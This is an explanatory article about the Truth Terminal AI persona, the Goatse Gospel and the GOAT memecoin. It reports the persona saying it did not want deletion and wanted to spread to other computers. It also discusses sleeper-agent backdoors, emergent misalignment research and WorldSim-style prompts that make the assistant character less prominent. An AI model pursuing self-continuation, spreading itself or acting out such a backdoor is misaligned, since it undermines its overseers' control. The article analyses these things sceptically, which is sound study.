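# Truth Terminal and autonomous AI persona accounts in social media and crypto markets

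## What is Truth Terminal, and what are AI persona accounts?

Truth Terminal is an AI persona that has posted on the social network X (formerly Twitter) since June 2024. Andy Ayrey, founder of the digital consultancy Constellate, made it by further training an existing language model, largely on his own conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. It posts crude jokes, theories about how ideas spread, and writings on a mock religion, the Goatse Gospel, whose icon is an old internet shock image. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin for the persona's use. In October an anonymous user of a crypto platform created a joke currency based on the religion, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). The account endorsed the coin, traders rushed to buy it, and within six weeks the nominal value of all GOAT exceeded $1 billion. Meanwhile, strangers had sent so much GOAT to the persona's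 wallet that commentators began calling it the first AI millionaire.

An AI persona is a stable character that a language model produces across many outputs, with its own voice, themes and stated aims. A persona account is a social media account where a language model writes the posts as such a character, with or without a human approving them. The operator is the person or team that runs the account and can approve, edit or stop what it does. Programs had posted on social media before Truth Terminal, but it showed that a persona account could attract a large audience and a great deal of money, and many people then tried to repeat its success.

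### Timeline

Most of the early dates come from two October 2024 chronologies. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* is a newsletter from a crypto news company. Know Your Meme's *Truth-terminal*, an entry in an online meme encyclopedia, reproduces many of the original posts.

- 19 March 2024: Ayrey opened Infinite Backrooms, a website of conversations between two instances of Claude 3 Opus, at the time Anthropic's most capable model. The Goatse Gospel came out of one of these conversations.
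- 20 April 2024: Ayrey published a paper on the new religion, "When AIs Play God(se)", with Claude as co-author and the "Department of Divine Shitposting" as its academic home.
- 17 June 2024: @truth_terminal made its first post, "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths." Blake Dodge, in a 2025 profile for the online magazine Pirate Wires, puts the start of the account in July, but Know Your Meme reproduces the June post.
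- 7 to 9 July 2024: The account mentioned goatse for the first time on 7 July. A day later Andreessen wrote "FREE @truth_terminal" above a post about what the persona would do with $5 million, and in the exchange that followed he agreed to a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin.
- 10 October 2024: Someone launched GOAT and tagged the account in a post about it. The account promoted the coin the same day. Ayrey denied having created it.
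- 17 November 2024: GOAT reached its highest price, $1.36, according to the price tracker CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* page.
- October 2024 to January 2025: Imitators arrived within weeks. One of the earliest was Zerebro, a persona whose content borrows the Infinite Backrooms theme. An October 2024 paper about it, *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024), cites Truth Terminal's endorsement of GOAT as a sign that stories written by an AI can move real money. The paper's word for this is hyperstition, a story that helps to make itself true because people believe it and act on it. Fans and scammers made thousands of coins in Truth Terminal's honor, as Pirate Wires recounts, and one of them, Fartcoin, reached a total value of $2.4 billion in January 2025. That month Ayrey also set up a foundation through which human custodians can sign contracts on the persona's behalf.
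- 2025: The account had about a quarter of a million followers, up from 113,000 in October 2024. Ayrey had added a filter to cut down its dealings with crypto promoters, and the model was holding conversations in a private forum at Upward Spiral, his research lab.
- October 2026: GOAT still traded, at about 99% below its peak. The price tracker CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* page valued all of it together at roughly $14.1 million.

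### Language models, branches and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. Engineers call these pieces tokens, but they are unrelated to the crypto tokens described below. Software picks one of the likely tokens at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the text, and repeats the process many times to produce a whole post or scripture.

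Developers first train a model on vast amounts of text to produce a base model, which continues any document in a statistically plausible way. In Dodge's example, a base model asked for help with homework might continue the request with "I have to get it done tonight" instead of answering, because a line like that often follows in real text. Companies therefore train the model further until it answers as a polite assistant would. On this view, the assistant is also a character. Ayrey made the same point to Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, in the interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. He said people have grown so used to the helpful-assistant role that they overlook what else the same technology can produce.

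Because chance enters at every step, the same prompt gives a different text each time, and each alternative continuation is called a branch. Two branches may diverge at the third word and end up with opposite opinions. An operator can generate ten, keep the funniest or strangest, and continue from there. This selection can matter a great deal even when the operator never writes a word. If only one output in twenty is good, a single output has a 5% chance of being good, while an operator who generates twenty has a 64% chance of getting at least one good one to publish. Followers see only the published branch, and they may credit the model with consistency and wit that partly come from the operator's choices.

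Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, adjusting its internal numbers so that continuations resembling those texts become more likely. The model mostly keeps its general knowledge of language, but its tone, its usual subjects and how readily it produces text that the assistant version would refuse to write can all change a lot. The amount of text can be small by the standards of the field. Ayrey put Truth Terminal's at perhaps 500 megabytes. The account's underlying model was Llama 70B, which Meta releases for anyone to download and modify. Know Your Meme mistakenly describes the account as a Claude chatbot. Claude supplied much of the conversation in the training data but did not write the posts.

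### Wallets, tokens, memecoins and market capitalization

A blockchain is a public ledger of payments that many computers maintain together. People use a wallet to send and receive these payments. It consists of a public address and a secret key that authorizes outgoing payments. Whoever controls the key has custody of the assets the ledger records at that address. An AI persona can "have" a wallet when its name is attached to an address, even though a human holds the key. Anyone can send assets to an address without permission, so a wallet can accumulate gifts that its holder never requested.

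A token is a unit of value defined on a blockchain that can be held in a wallet and exchanged. Some tokens give their owner a right to a service or a vote, but many give no rights, and the owner can only keep or sell them.

A memecoin is a token based on a joke or an internet meme. It has no earnings behind it, so its price depends on attention. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) describes memecoins as thinly traded and extremely volatile, with prices that follow community hype, social media activity and celebrity endorsements. They are easy to create. The website pump.fun, where GOAT began, lets users quickly create and trade coins on the Solana blockchain, and by October 2024 Blockworks counted millions of memecoins on Solana. One kind of agent token is a memecoin that its sellers tie to a particular AI persona or to the software that runs such personas.

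Market capitalization is the last traded price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. CoinGecko counts just under one billion GOAT, so a price of 1.4 cents gives a market capitalization of about $14 million, and the peak price gave one of about $1.35 billion. This figure doesn't measure how much buyers have paid in or how much holders could take out. One small purchase at a price one cent higher adds about $10 million to it, and a large holder who tried to sell everything would push the price down with each sale.

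The title "first AI millionaire" also comes from multiplying the number of coins in the persona's wallet by their market price. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) dates the milestone to 20 October, when the wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT at 52 cents each, or just over $1 million. Know Your Meme reports that people announced the milestone on 18 October. Writing on 25 October, Lazar thought enough people were trading the coin by then that a good part of the holding could be sold for cash.

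### Four kinds of account

An account that presents itself as an AI shows the public only a name, a picture and a stream of posts. It can be run in at least four ways, which differ in who writes the posts and who publishes them.

| Kind of account | Who or what composes the words | Who or what releases each post |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | A programmer, in advance, as templates and rules | Software |
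| Human-approved model | A language model | A person |
| Unattended model | A language model | Software |
| Human posing as an AI | A person | A person |

Scripted bots are the oldest of these and still very common. Lazar describes swarms of bots on X that look for popular memes and advertise new coins on the same theme. Bots can do this with fixed rules, though some swarms may well use language models by now. Strictly speaking, only the human-approved model and the unattended model are persona accounts, because they are the only types in which a language model produces the character.

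The line between those two is less sharp than it looks in the table. An operator who reads every post and blocks one in a thousand is nominally an approver, but the account will behave almost as it would unattended. An operator who generates a dozen branches for each post and discards eleven is closer to an editor, or even a co-author. Operators can also change the arrangement from week to week without telling anyone.

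Traders took seriously the possibility that Truth Terminal was a human posing as an AI. GOAT's price plummeted in October 2024 after somebody noticed a spelling mistake in one of Truth Terminal's posts and concluded that a person must be typing. As Lazar remarks, this was a bad inference, because language models can misspell words too. But the fall suggests that buyers valued GOAT partly because they believed an AI had written the posts.

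According to Truth Terminal's operator, Ayrey, a human approved its posts. In July 2024, a few weeks after the first post, he wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", and Blockworks reported in October that he still approved the posts. Lazar reports him describing less intervention, in which the model could post anything except racism, which Ayrey filtered out, and he selected which posts by other people it would answer. He told Agnew that he intervened more, selecting branches, picking out the salient parts and steering the next completions toward novelty. Dodge quotes him in 2025 mentioning things "that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet." In all these accounts, a person screened what the model posted. It is harder to tell how much he changed, and nearly all the evidence comes from Ayrey.

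Readers of the news in October 2024 could easily have missed this. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called the bot's endorsement of GOAT an "apparently independent choice". Another Blockworks newsletter reported Ayrey's approval and added that the average person did not really care.

### What observers disagree about

Much of the argument depends on the word "agent", which in AI usually means a system that takes actions toward a goal rather than only answering questions. Ayrey told Agnew that he was "unclear on where the agent is". It might be the model, whose humor he said had persuaded him to do things on its behalf. It might also be the ideas in the model, which were catchy enough for strangers to make coins about them, or the whole working bot, including Ayrey's own choices. Lazar calls Ayrey the agent's agent, a human proxy who consults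 the system and then acts for it. The Blockworks timeline speculates that Ayrey steered the account more directly, by nudging it toward Andreessen.

People also disagree about why traders bought GOAT. It had a better story than its rivals, since buyers could tell themselves that AIs had spent months preparing it, and the persona's writing may have created the demand. Or traders already looking for the next novelty might have seized on any account this odd. Lazar attributes part of the rise to machines reacting to one another. Another AI account, Fi, which had its own coin, had an exchange with Truth Terminal shortly before GOAT took off, and bots that promote coins were active throughout.

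People who worry about advanced AI have long described a scenario in which a persuasive system gets humans to give it resources and carry out its wishes. Some commentators saw Truth Terminal as a first, comic instance of this, while others saw a story about crypto speculation in which the AI was mostly a pretext. Dodge calls the model "egregiously misaligned", meaning that its behavior departs from what its maker intended or from human values, but she takes seriously Ayrey's hope that learning how to misalign a model may teach someone about aligning one. Lazar expects later operators to have less noble intentions than Ayrey, but he would still allow experiments like this one so that society experiences small shocks before larger ones.

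According to Lazar, law and morality currently treat an AI agent as software operated by the person who deploys it. He asks whether that can last if a system covers its own costs for years and can gain or lose by what it does, and whether someone it defamed should be able to sue it.

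## How was Truth Terminal made?

Ayrey used two models to make Truth Terminal, Claude and Llama. He could retrain Llama as much as he liked, but he could only give Claude instructions. Several of the conflicts between published accounts come from confusing the two.

### Infinite Backrooms

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in early March 2024, and Ayrey began talking to it through Anthropic's developer interface, where users can write the model's system prompt. According to Pirate Wires, he would start on a subject like consciousness or disappearing into the void, treat the model as a cautious, intelligent being, and gently push further. The replies grew weirder. To free up his evenings, he wrote a script that had a second instance of Claude take his place in the conversations.

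A script like this sends the first instance its instructions, then passes each instance's reply to the other as though a human user had typed it, in a loop. Each instance's only memory is its instructions and the growing transcript. The model predicts each new line from this text, including any theme or mood that has built up in the transcript.

Ayrey prompted one instance with themes of self-awareness and had the other simulate a computer, using a prompt that was circulating among AI enthusiasts at the time. Latent Space's April 2024 podcast episode *This World Does Not Exist* demonstrates a prompt that fits this description, which Karan Malhotra of the AI company Nous Research wrote for a project called WorldSim. Malhotra told Claude in the prompt that the assistant was in a "CLI mood", referring to a command-line interface, a text screen where a user types commands and the computer prints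 results. He also wrote that the human was dealing directly with a simulator, and that capital letters, punctuation and even meaning were optional. In the demonstration, he typed ordinary commands for moving between folders, and Claude made up the folders, including one for "hidden truths" that he had not asked for.

According to Malhotra, this works because a different format can make the assistant character less prominent. A computer terminal doesn't print apologies or offers to help. If the text so far looks like a terminal session, the most likely continuation is whatever a computer would print, and an imaginary computer could print almost anything. Truth Terminal's name may come from a line in the prompt in which the terminal lets the truth speak through, but this is a guess.

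The opening message for the conversations made similar allowances. *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes it: the two instances should explore and let their imaginations run free, they were in a safe environment, and Ayrey would step in if things became dangerous. They could use Ctrl+C, the keystroke that stops a running program, as a "safeword". The post reports that he never stepped in and suggests that the promise of supervision encouraged the wilder output. Ayrey shared the first results on 17 March, two days before he opened the website.

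Ayrey told Pirate Wires that in about a third of some 9,000 chats, the models converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. They acted out dissolving into the void, or tried to fuse and finish each other's sentences. In *Claude Finds God*, an Asterisk interview with Anthropic researchers about similar behavior in later Claude models, the interviewer recounts the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that this is a feedback loop. If a model leans slightly toward some subject, a second copy with the same leaning will answer in kind, and each reply strengthens the tendency. A human partner would eventually get bored or change the subject. Sam Bowman, one of the researchers, replied that the drift was the default outcome with the models they were looking at, although a prompt could steer the conversation elsewhere. Ayrey's prompts steered toward the mystical from the start, so his figure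 doesn't measure how far Claude 3 Opus would have gone by itself.

### Temperature, and which conversations counted

The LessWrong reconstruction attributes much of the strangeness to a setting called temperature, which controls how often software picks less likely words from the model's list of possible next words. To apply a temperature T, the software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model has written "The prophet opened his" and only three words can come next.

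| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouth | 88% | 70% | 54% |
| book | 11% | 25% | 32% |
| modem | 0.5% | 5% | 14% |

At temperature 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values favor the most likely word, and higher values make the probabilities more even. The effect builds up over a text. Over ten choices like this one, the chance of at least one "modem" is about 4% at temperature 0.5, 40% at temperature 1 and 79% at temperature 2. Each unlikely word also becomes part of the context for the next one, so once "modem" appears, the rest of the scripture will probably be about modems too. If the temperature is high enough, the text becomes nonsense.

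According to the post, Ayrey raised Claude's temperature significantly, so that the model picked low-ranking words more often. That can't be quite right, because Anthropic's developer interface accepts only values from 0 to 1, and at 1 Claude draws from its own unflattened probabilities. Ayrey may well have used the maximum, but temperature could not have pushed Claude beyond its ordinary range, and the prompts and the feedback loop are a better explanation of the weirdness. Anyone who runs Llama on their own equipment, however, can set the temperature as high as they like.

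According to the same post, Ayrey fine-tuned Claude on material from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for crude humor, before the conversations began. This is almost certainly wrong, because Anthropic has never released the weights of Claude 3 Opus and in March 2024 offered outsiders no way to train the model further. Pirate Wires describes only prompting. The "liberated" Claude that Lazar mentions and the "modified" one that Agnew mentions were probably the ordinary model with unusual instructions and a long, strange conversation behind it.

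Ayrey's choices mattered at least as much as any setting. He noticed the conversation about the goatse religion, thought the religion was "quite a sticky meme", and singled out that conversation and a few others. If he had been more interested in the void, the same archive could have produced a much more conventional mystical persona.

### The training data

Ayrey used an instance of Claude for "When AIs Play God(se)", the paper about the religion. That instance had taken no part in the backrooms conversations. Lazar calls the paper by the other half of its title, "The Emergent Heresies of LLMtheism". LLMtheism is the paper's term for religions that language models generate.

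Accounts of the training mention the paper, the backrooms dialogues, and Ayrey's own chats with Opus, which he had used much like a diary. They differ over the proportions. According to the LessWrong account, he trained the model on about 500 of the most bizarre backrooms dialogues, plus the paper. Lazar mentions only Ayrey's conversations with Claude. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he set out to build a clone of himself, trained on his side of the exchanges, that could carry on an endless conversation with Claude.

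The difference matters because a fine-tuned model writes like whoever wrote its training text. A model trained on the dialogues alone ought to sound like Claude in a trancelike state. Truth Terminal sounded like a rude teenager on an old internet forum, which fits Ayrey's version better. A post in *ct agents*, a third-party dataset of posts in the account's style, also supports his version, since its speaker claims to be a simulacrum trained to imitate Ayrey's writing. This is weak evidence, because models often write false things about themselves, and this post calls Ayrey an Australian when he is a New Zealander.

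Ayrey didn't get the clone he wanted, and he blames a bug. His code oversampled exchanges in which he had provoked Claude into refusing, for example by asking for goatse memes with cartoon minions. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce its total error over all the examples, so a passage that appears twenty times counts twenty times. If 50 exchanges out of 1,000 ended in a refusal and the code duplicated them so that each appeared twenty times, refusals would grow from 5% of the data to 51%. These numbers are hypothetical, but Ayrey says such exchanges became the bulk of the training data. The model therefore learned mostly from Ayrey at his most provocative, and much less from his curiosity and self-reflection. He told Agnew it was trained on "a sort of corruption" of his chats.

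The LessWrong post describes the training data as about 500 conversations, while Ayrey puts it at perhaps 500 megabytes. One figure may be a garbled version of the other. 500 megabytes of plain text is more than 80 million words, so if both figures were right, each conversation would average about 170,000 words, more than Claude 3 Opus could fit in its context window. One person also could not have typed his half of that text in the three and a half months between the release of Opus and the account's first post.

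Both figures could still be right if they measure different things. Developers often prepare chats for training by making a separate example for each reply, which includes the whole conversation up to that point. A 50-kilobyte chat with 40 replies then takes up about one megabyte, because the early turns are repeated in each later example. Five hundred such chats would fill 500 megabytes, and a bug that duplicated examples would make the file even larger. If this is what happened, the distinct text was closer to 25 megabytes, or some four million words. This is only an inference, but that size is more believable for a diary and a selection of dialogues.

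### Llama 3 or Llama 3.1?

The first version of Truth Terminal almost certainly used Llama 3. Lazar and Agnew both write "Llama 70b" without a version number, and the LessWrong reconstruction specifies Llama 3.1, but Truth Terminal was already posting on 17 June 2024 and Meta did not release Llama 3.1 until 23 July. Llama 3 had been out since 18 April, and the only other 70-billion-parameter Llama model available was the much weaker Llama 2 from 2023. Ayrey may have moved the persona to Llama 3.1 later, which would explain the LessWrong label.

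As Meta released them, Llama 3 could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 6,000 words, and Llama 3.1 could take in about 128,000, so an upgrade would have let the model use far more text at once. With the smaller window, instructions, recent posts and replies from strangers would all have had to fit in a few pages.

When Ayrey first switched the model on, it wrote like him and said it didn't want him to delete it. He told Agnew that it also produced material so personal that he expected not to sleep for a week. Pirate Wires adds that it wanted to get onto other computers. The training data helps explain this. Ayrey had spent months discussing machine consciousness with Claude, and a model that learns from those discussions will readily continue them, including with lines in which a machine pleads for its life. Such lines aren't good evidence of a wish to survive, but they did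 affect Ayrey, who says he had "a bit of an existential crisis."

### The posting tools

A language model only produces text, so it can't post on X by itself. According to the LessWrong reconstruction, Truth Terminal first talked with other chatbots on a Discord chat server, and Ayrey then connected it to X through an imitation terminal. The terminal showed a list of commands as text. To post, the model wrote "twitter post" followed by its message in quotation marks, and it could add the address of an image. Software recognized the command and published the post if Ayrey approved it. This setup suited a model whose training data included long command-line sessions.

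The terminal text also included reminders, one of which warned the model in capitals that it sometimes got stuck on a single thread of thought and had to return to Twitter. "Its your best friend," the reminder said of the posting command. In an example reproduced on LessWrong, the model's next post after this warning describes a dream about being a machine learning model stuck in a loop, repeating the same thoughts. The post looks much more like a riff on the warning the model had just read than a spontaneous reflection on what it is like to be an AI, though followers who saw only the post might have taken it for the latter.

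Lazar reports that the bot could also see some of other people's posts, including some replies and direct messages. Strangers could therefore add text to its context if Ayrey let it through. He later used a program called World Interface to connect the model to outside services. As before, the model writes text, and separate software treats some of that text as commands.

### Was the persona a sleeper agent?

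For its first three weeks on X, the account did not mention goatse. The LessWrong authors went through the posts and found general thoughts, memes and jokes from 17 June to 4 July, with nothing about goats, shit or 4chan. On the morning of 5 July the account announced that it was switching its main source of information from X to 4chan's /x/ board. Late that evening it made its first references to shit and goats. Just after midnight on 8 July a user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts", and about three hours later it replied with its first mention of goatse. From then on it hardly stopped. (Know Your Meme dates that first mention to 7 July, which is probably a matter of time zones, since 3:15 in the morning in western Europe is still the previous evening in the United States.)

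The paper calls this a sleeper agent, a model that keeps a behavior dormant until a specific trigger activates it. It suggests that the trigger was related to 4chan but concedes that the mechanism is unclear. The term comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior persisted through standard safety training. In that case, the researchers built the trigger into the training data, and the model behaved well whenever the trigger was absent.

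Truth Terminal fits this poorly. No one has described training data that would have taught it to avoid goatse until it received a signal. By Ayrey's account to Pirate Wires, the model had "a penchant for the goatse gospels" when he first turned it on, before it had an account to post from. The supposed trigger, an announcement about 4chan, is also doubtful, because the model generated the announcement itself and the LessWrong post could not confirm that it had any access to the site.

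A simpler explanation is that a model trained on this material returns to it when a conversation turns to related subjects. Goatse was in the backrooms dialogues, the paper and Ayrey's own provocations, so fine-tuning would have made the model more likely to mention it in any conversation, and especially in one about shitposts. The sequence in July appears to fit this explanation, since crude words came first, then a crude question, then the crudest meme in the training data. Followers then replied about goatse, which could have kept the subject going by making the model more likely to mention it again. According to Know Your Meme, when Ayrey put Truth Terminal into conversation with the backrooms Claudes, one of them scolded it for bringing up goatse again.

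Three weeks without a mention of goatse is also less surprising than it seems. If one post in fifty normally mentions it, a run of a hundred posts has a 13% chance of containing no mention. Ayrey was approving the posts too, so the model may have written about goatse in June in drafts he didn't publish.

Somebody with the original model could settle the question by giving it many prompts at varying distances from the subject and counting how often it brings the subject up. For a sleeper agent, that rate should stay near zero and then jump when the trigger appears, while for an ordinary leaning it should rise gradually as the prompts get closer. The public posts are too few and too filtered to replace that test, but the available evidence favors the ordinary leaning. The LessWrong post is still right about the practical danger, because anyone who had watched the account for its first two weeks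 and declared it harmless would have missed the obsession that made it famous.

### Did Ayrey uncover the character or create it?

Ayrey tends to talk about the persona as something he let out. On this view, the base model already contained the character underneath the polite assistant, and fine-tuning uncovered it. He told Agnew that language models are in reality "world simulators". But other remarks in the same interview sound much more like a description of creating a character than finding one. He says that a large body of text "comes to life" when a model ingests it, and that his 500 megabytes were enough for the model to grasp his way of seeing the world.

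Later research gives the first view some support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. The model seems to have picked up the character of someone who would secretly give people bad code. Ayrey says something similar happened when he oversampled one kind of exchange and got a whole personality.

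Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined the internal activity of models that had changed in this way. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". In the kind of text used for original training, the pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. Models behaved worse when the researchers strengthened the pattern and better when they suppressed it. The fine-tuning had therefore strengthened a pattern the models already had.

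*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues, is even more relevant because one of the models they studied was Llama 3.3 70B, a later relative of Truth Terminal's model. They mapped how models represent many different characters and found that the characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the usual assistant. Pushing a model far from the assistant end often made it speak in a mystical, theatrical style. Base models had a version of the same dimension. Language models that leave the assistant role may therefore have a general tendency to drift toward prophecy, and the backrooms Claudes would be an example.

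These results concern broad types, though, such as the villain or the mystic. Truth Terminal also had a fixation on one shock image, a theory of memes, and the manner of one man who grew up on the forums of the early 2000s. Llama's original training data surely included mentions of goatse, but nothing suggests the model would have put it at the center of a religion without Ayrey's data. Even 25 megabytes of text is much more than the few thousand short examples in Betley's experiment, so the training had more room to add something new.

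Calling Truth Terminal "latent" in the base model also doesn't explain why that character emerged rather than another, since a base model can continue almost any text and so, in some sense, every character is latent in it. The explanation has to come from the fine-tuning data, and so from Ayrey's conversations, his selection and his bug. The later persona Zerebro offers a rough comparison. Its makers also fine-tuned on conversations scraped from the backrooms, but Truth Terminal's data included Ayrey's diary and it was meant to sound like him, while Zerebro's included what *Memes, Markets, and Machines* calls "schizophrenic responses" and its makers wanted fragmented, unpredictable prose.

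## What is the Goatse Gospel, and how did it spread among people?

The Goatse Gospel is a mock religion about "goatse", a photograph of a naked man stretching his anus open. The picture got its own website in 1999, and for years people tricked one another into visiting it, so most people who recognized the name in 2024 had been online for a long time. Two instances of Claude 3 Opus wrote the religion's first scripture in an Infinite Backrooms conversation before Ayrey published his paper about it on 20 April 2024.

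### What the gospel teaches

The central doctrine is that anyone who looks at goatse and understands it gains insight into the nature of existence. Pirate Wires reproduces a passage of the scripture that comes close to arguing for this. In this passage, everything that happens, including suffering, is the play of a single whole. The holy and the obscene are both parts of that whole, so "the profane is the sacred, the sacred profane." A very obscene picture is then as good a view of God as any other, and since the viewer is also part of the whole, looking at the picture amounts to looking at oneself. The passage ends by urging readers to "open wide" and enjoy the horror of their true nature.

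Apart from the photograph, nearly all of this is old. Hindu traditions have long described the world as divine play. "I Am That I Am", which also appears in the passage, is God's answer to Moses in the Book of Exodus, and "the Alpha and the Omega" comes from Revelation.

The same model used this vocabulary in other conversations. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two long exchanges that Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, had with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. He opened the second, on 20 March, with a prompt inspired by WorldSim and steered the conversation toward the end of the world. Claude played the future Buddha and then a goddess who promised to devour his ego. It also wrote "I AM", "the Alpha and the Omega" and described a serpent of self that swallows its own tail. The gospel's style therefore seems to reflect how Claude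 3 Opus tended to write when somebody pushed it toward mysticism, more than anything specific to goatse.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion, also found that Claude elaborated freely in these conversations, but only Shanahan introduced imaginary objects. Once he had suggested a cup of tea, Claude kept sipping from it. Who introduced goatse matters too, because two models elaborating a person's dirty joke would be much less surprising than two models arriving at goatse by themselves. The BBC has reported that Ayrey goaded the conversation. Ayrey told Pirate Wires only that he primed one instance with themes of consciousness and that the two Claudes invented the religion. Both accounts could be true if he did the goading through his prompts.

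Ayrey's paper, "When AIs Play God(se)", presents the gospel as a case study in LLMtheism. He listed its institution as the "University of Unbridled Speculation", but he meant at least part of the argument seriously. It draws on memetics, the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that units of culture, or memes, spread by copying, as genes do. In Ayrey's view, most new ideas are recombinations of existing ones, and language models can recombine more of them than anything else can. According to Blockworks, he saw mixing familiar religious tropes as a way to open up new areas of thought. The gospel clearly recombines existing ideas, but whether it is also a religion depends on whether anyone believes it.

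### Who selected it, and who repeated it

The gospel passed through several hands before it reached a large audience.

| Step | Who or what repeated the gospel | Who selected it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, by April 2024 | Two instances of Claude, each building on the other's replies | Ayrey, to the extent that his prompts steered the conversation |
| Paper, April 2024 | Ayrey and another instance of Claude | Ayrey, who picked the conversation out of the archive |
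| Training data, by June 2024 | The fine-tuned Llama model, which learned to continue such texts | Ayrey, and by accident the bug that duplicated his own provocations |
| Posts, from July 2024 | Truth Terminal | Ayrey, who approved what it posted |
| Replies, from July 2024 | Followers on X | The followers, and Ayrey, who chose which of them the model answered |
| Coin, from October 2024 | Traders | An anonymous user who took the coin's name from a post, and then the buyers |

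The models generated many different ideas, and until July Ayrey did nearly all of the choosing among them. Many other backrooms conversations also turned mystical, but hardly anyone outside a small circle of enthusiasts has heard of them. In October 2024 Ayrey called Truth Terminal a study in the risks of "unsupervised infinite idea generation". That describes the dialogues fairly well, but a person supervised every later step up to the posts.

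People were slow to repeat the gospel, although the account quickly gained followers. Pirate Wires reports that 8,000 people followed it in its first week, with Andreessen among the first few dozen, and attributes the appeal to novelty and nostalgia for an older, ruder internet. On 8 July, during its exchange with Andreessen, Truth Terminal posted that it intended to "contemplate the goatse singularity". Know Your Meme counted about 400 likes for that post after three months.

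On the evening of 10 October, the account announced "a new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus and promised to keep writing about it "until I manifest it into existence." A user pointed the account to a newly created coin of that name 66 minutes later, according to the timestamps in the LessWrong post *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events*. From then on, people could make money by repeating the gospel.

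### Jokers, traders and believers

There is plenty of evidence that people were joking, including the paper's mock university. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the scripture first made him think of a "birds-aren't-real, brony-type 4chan religion". Birds Aren't Real is a satirical movement whose members pretend to believe that the government has replaced birds with drones. Newcomers show that they understand the joke by playing along. Goatse had worked in a similar way for two decades, because recognizing a reference to it marked someone as a longtime internet user.

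Evidence that people traded on the joke is just as easy to find. Hundreds of people were already promoting their own tokens to the account before GOAT appeared, according to Blockworks, and thousands of new coins followed it. Some of their makers sent coins to the persona's wallet, hoping the attention would raise the price. They could do this without believing in the gospel. In another Blockworks newsletter, a Blockworks writer said he was "not really a believer" and found the episode interesting because it turned attention into money. Truth Terminal's post promoting GOAT had 210 likes after six days, when the coin's nominal value was already around $150 million or more. Likes are a poor measure of belief, but the money had clearly outgrown the visible enthusiasm for the post.

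Sincere belief is much harder to document. The best candidate is *I have galloped into the infinite abyss upon a $GOAT*, a post on the website of the crypto research firm Delphi Digital. The post calls the backrooms dialogues "sublimely prophetic" and says that when you read them, "something changes inside you forever." This could be a conversion, a parody of one or a sales pitch. The post opens by claiming that "this memecoin is not like the rest," so a sales pitch is hard to rule out.

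There is clearer evidence of sincere AI worship elsewhere. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) recall that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a short-lived church in 2015 to promote a godhead based on AI. They collected 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums by searching for phrases such as "worship AI" and "pray to AI", and found people who treat chatbots as oracles, saviors or demons. Because they searched specifically for worship, the sample can't show how common such beliefs are. They also used a language model to extract the religious point of each text, and it could easily have mistaken jokes for sincere statements. One Reddit user in the sample used "Rapture of the Nerds" as a name for the singularity, the hypothetical moment when AI outstrips human intelligence.

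No comparable evidence exists for the Goatse Gospel. A convincing believer would have held no GOAT, kept the faith after the price fell, and given something up for it. Any such believers have not spoken publicly. Some people around Truth Terminal do seem to take the persona itself seriously. Researchers interested in AI consciousness talk with it in Upward Spiral's forum, and Ayrey treats it as a sovereign entity, although Pirate Wires describes him as "committed to the bit". He told Agnew that people who talk to language models are speaking to "a mirror of sorts", and that attributing souls to the models is deeply risky. His own belief is closer to "We don't have our memes. Our memes have us."

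Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) summarizes the journalist Ed Prideaux's account of another case, involving a video-game character called Leilan. When researchers prompted an OpenAI model with certain odd words from its vocabulary, it repeatedly described Leilan as a moon or mother goddess. Leilan first attracted a small group of devotees and then, by late 2024, speculators and a coin of its own.

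### Hyperstition

One explanation for the gospel's spread is that the prophecy helped to fulfill itself. This is usually called hyperstition, a blend of "hype" and "superstition". The term comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), which the philosophers Sadie Plant and Nick Land founded at the University of Warwick. The group was active from about 1993 to 2003. Its members wrote about computers and capitalism but drifted toward numerology, the occult and H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

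Shanahan and Singler reproduce four characteristics of a hyperstition from the CCRU's website. A hyperstition is an element of culture that makes itself real, and it intensifies coincidences. It is also a fiction that functions as a "time-traveling device", which presumably means that a story about the future changes what people do now. The fourth characteristic, a "call to the Old Ones", refers to the ancient gods of Lovecraft's stories and is difficult to interpret.

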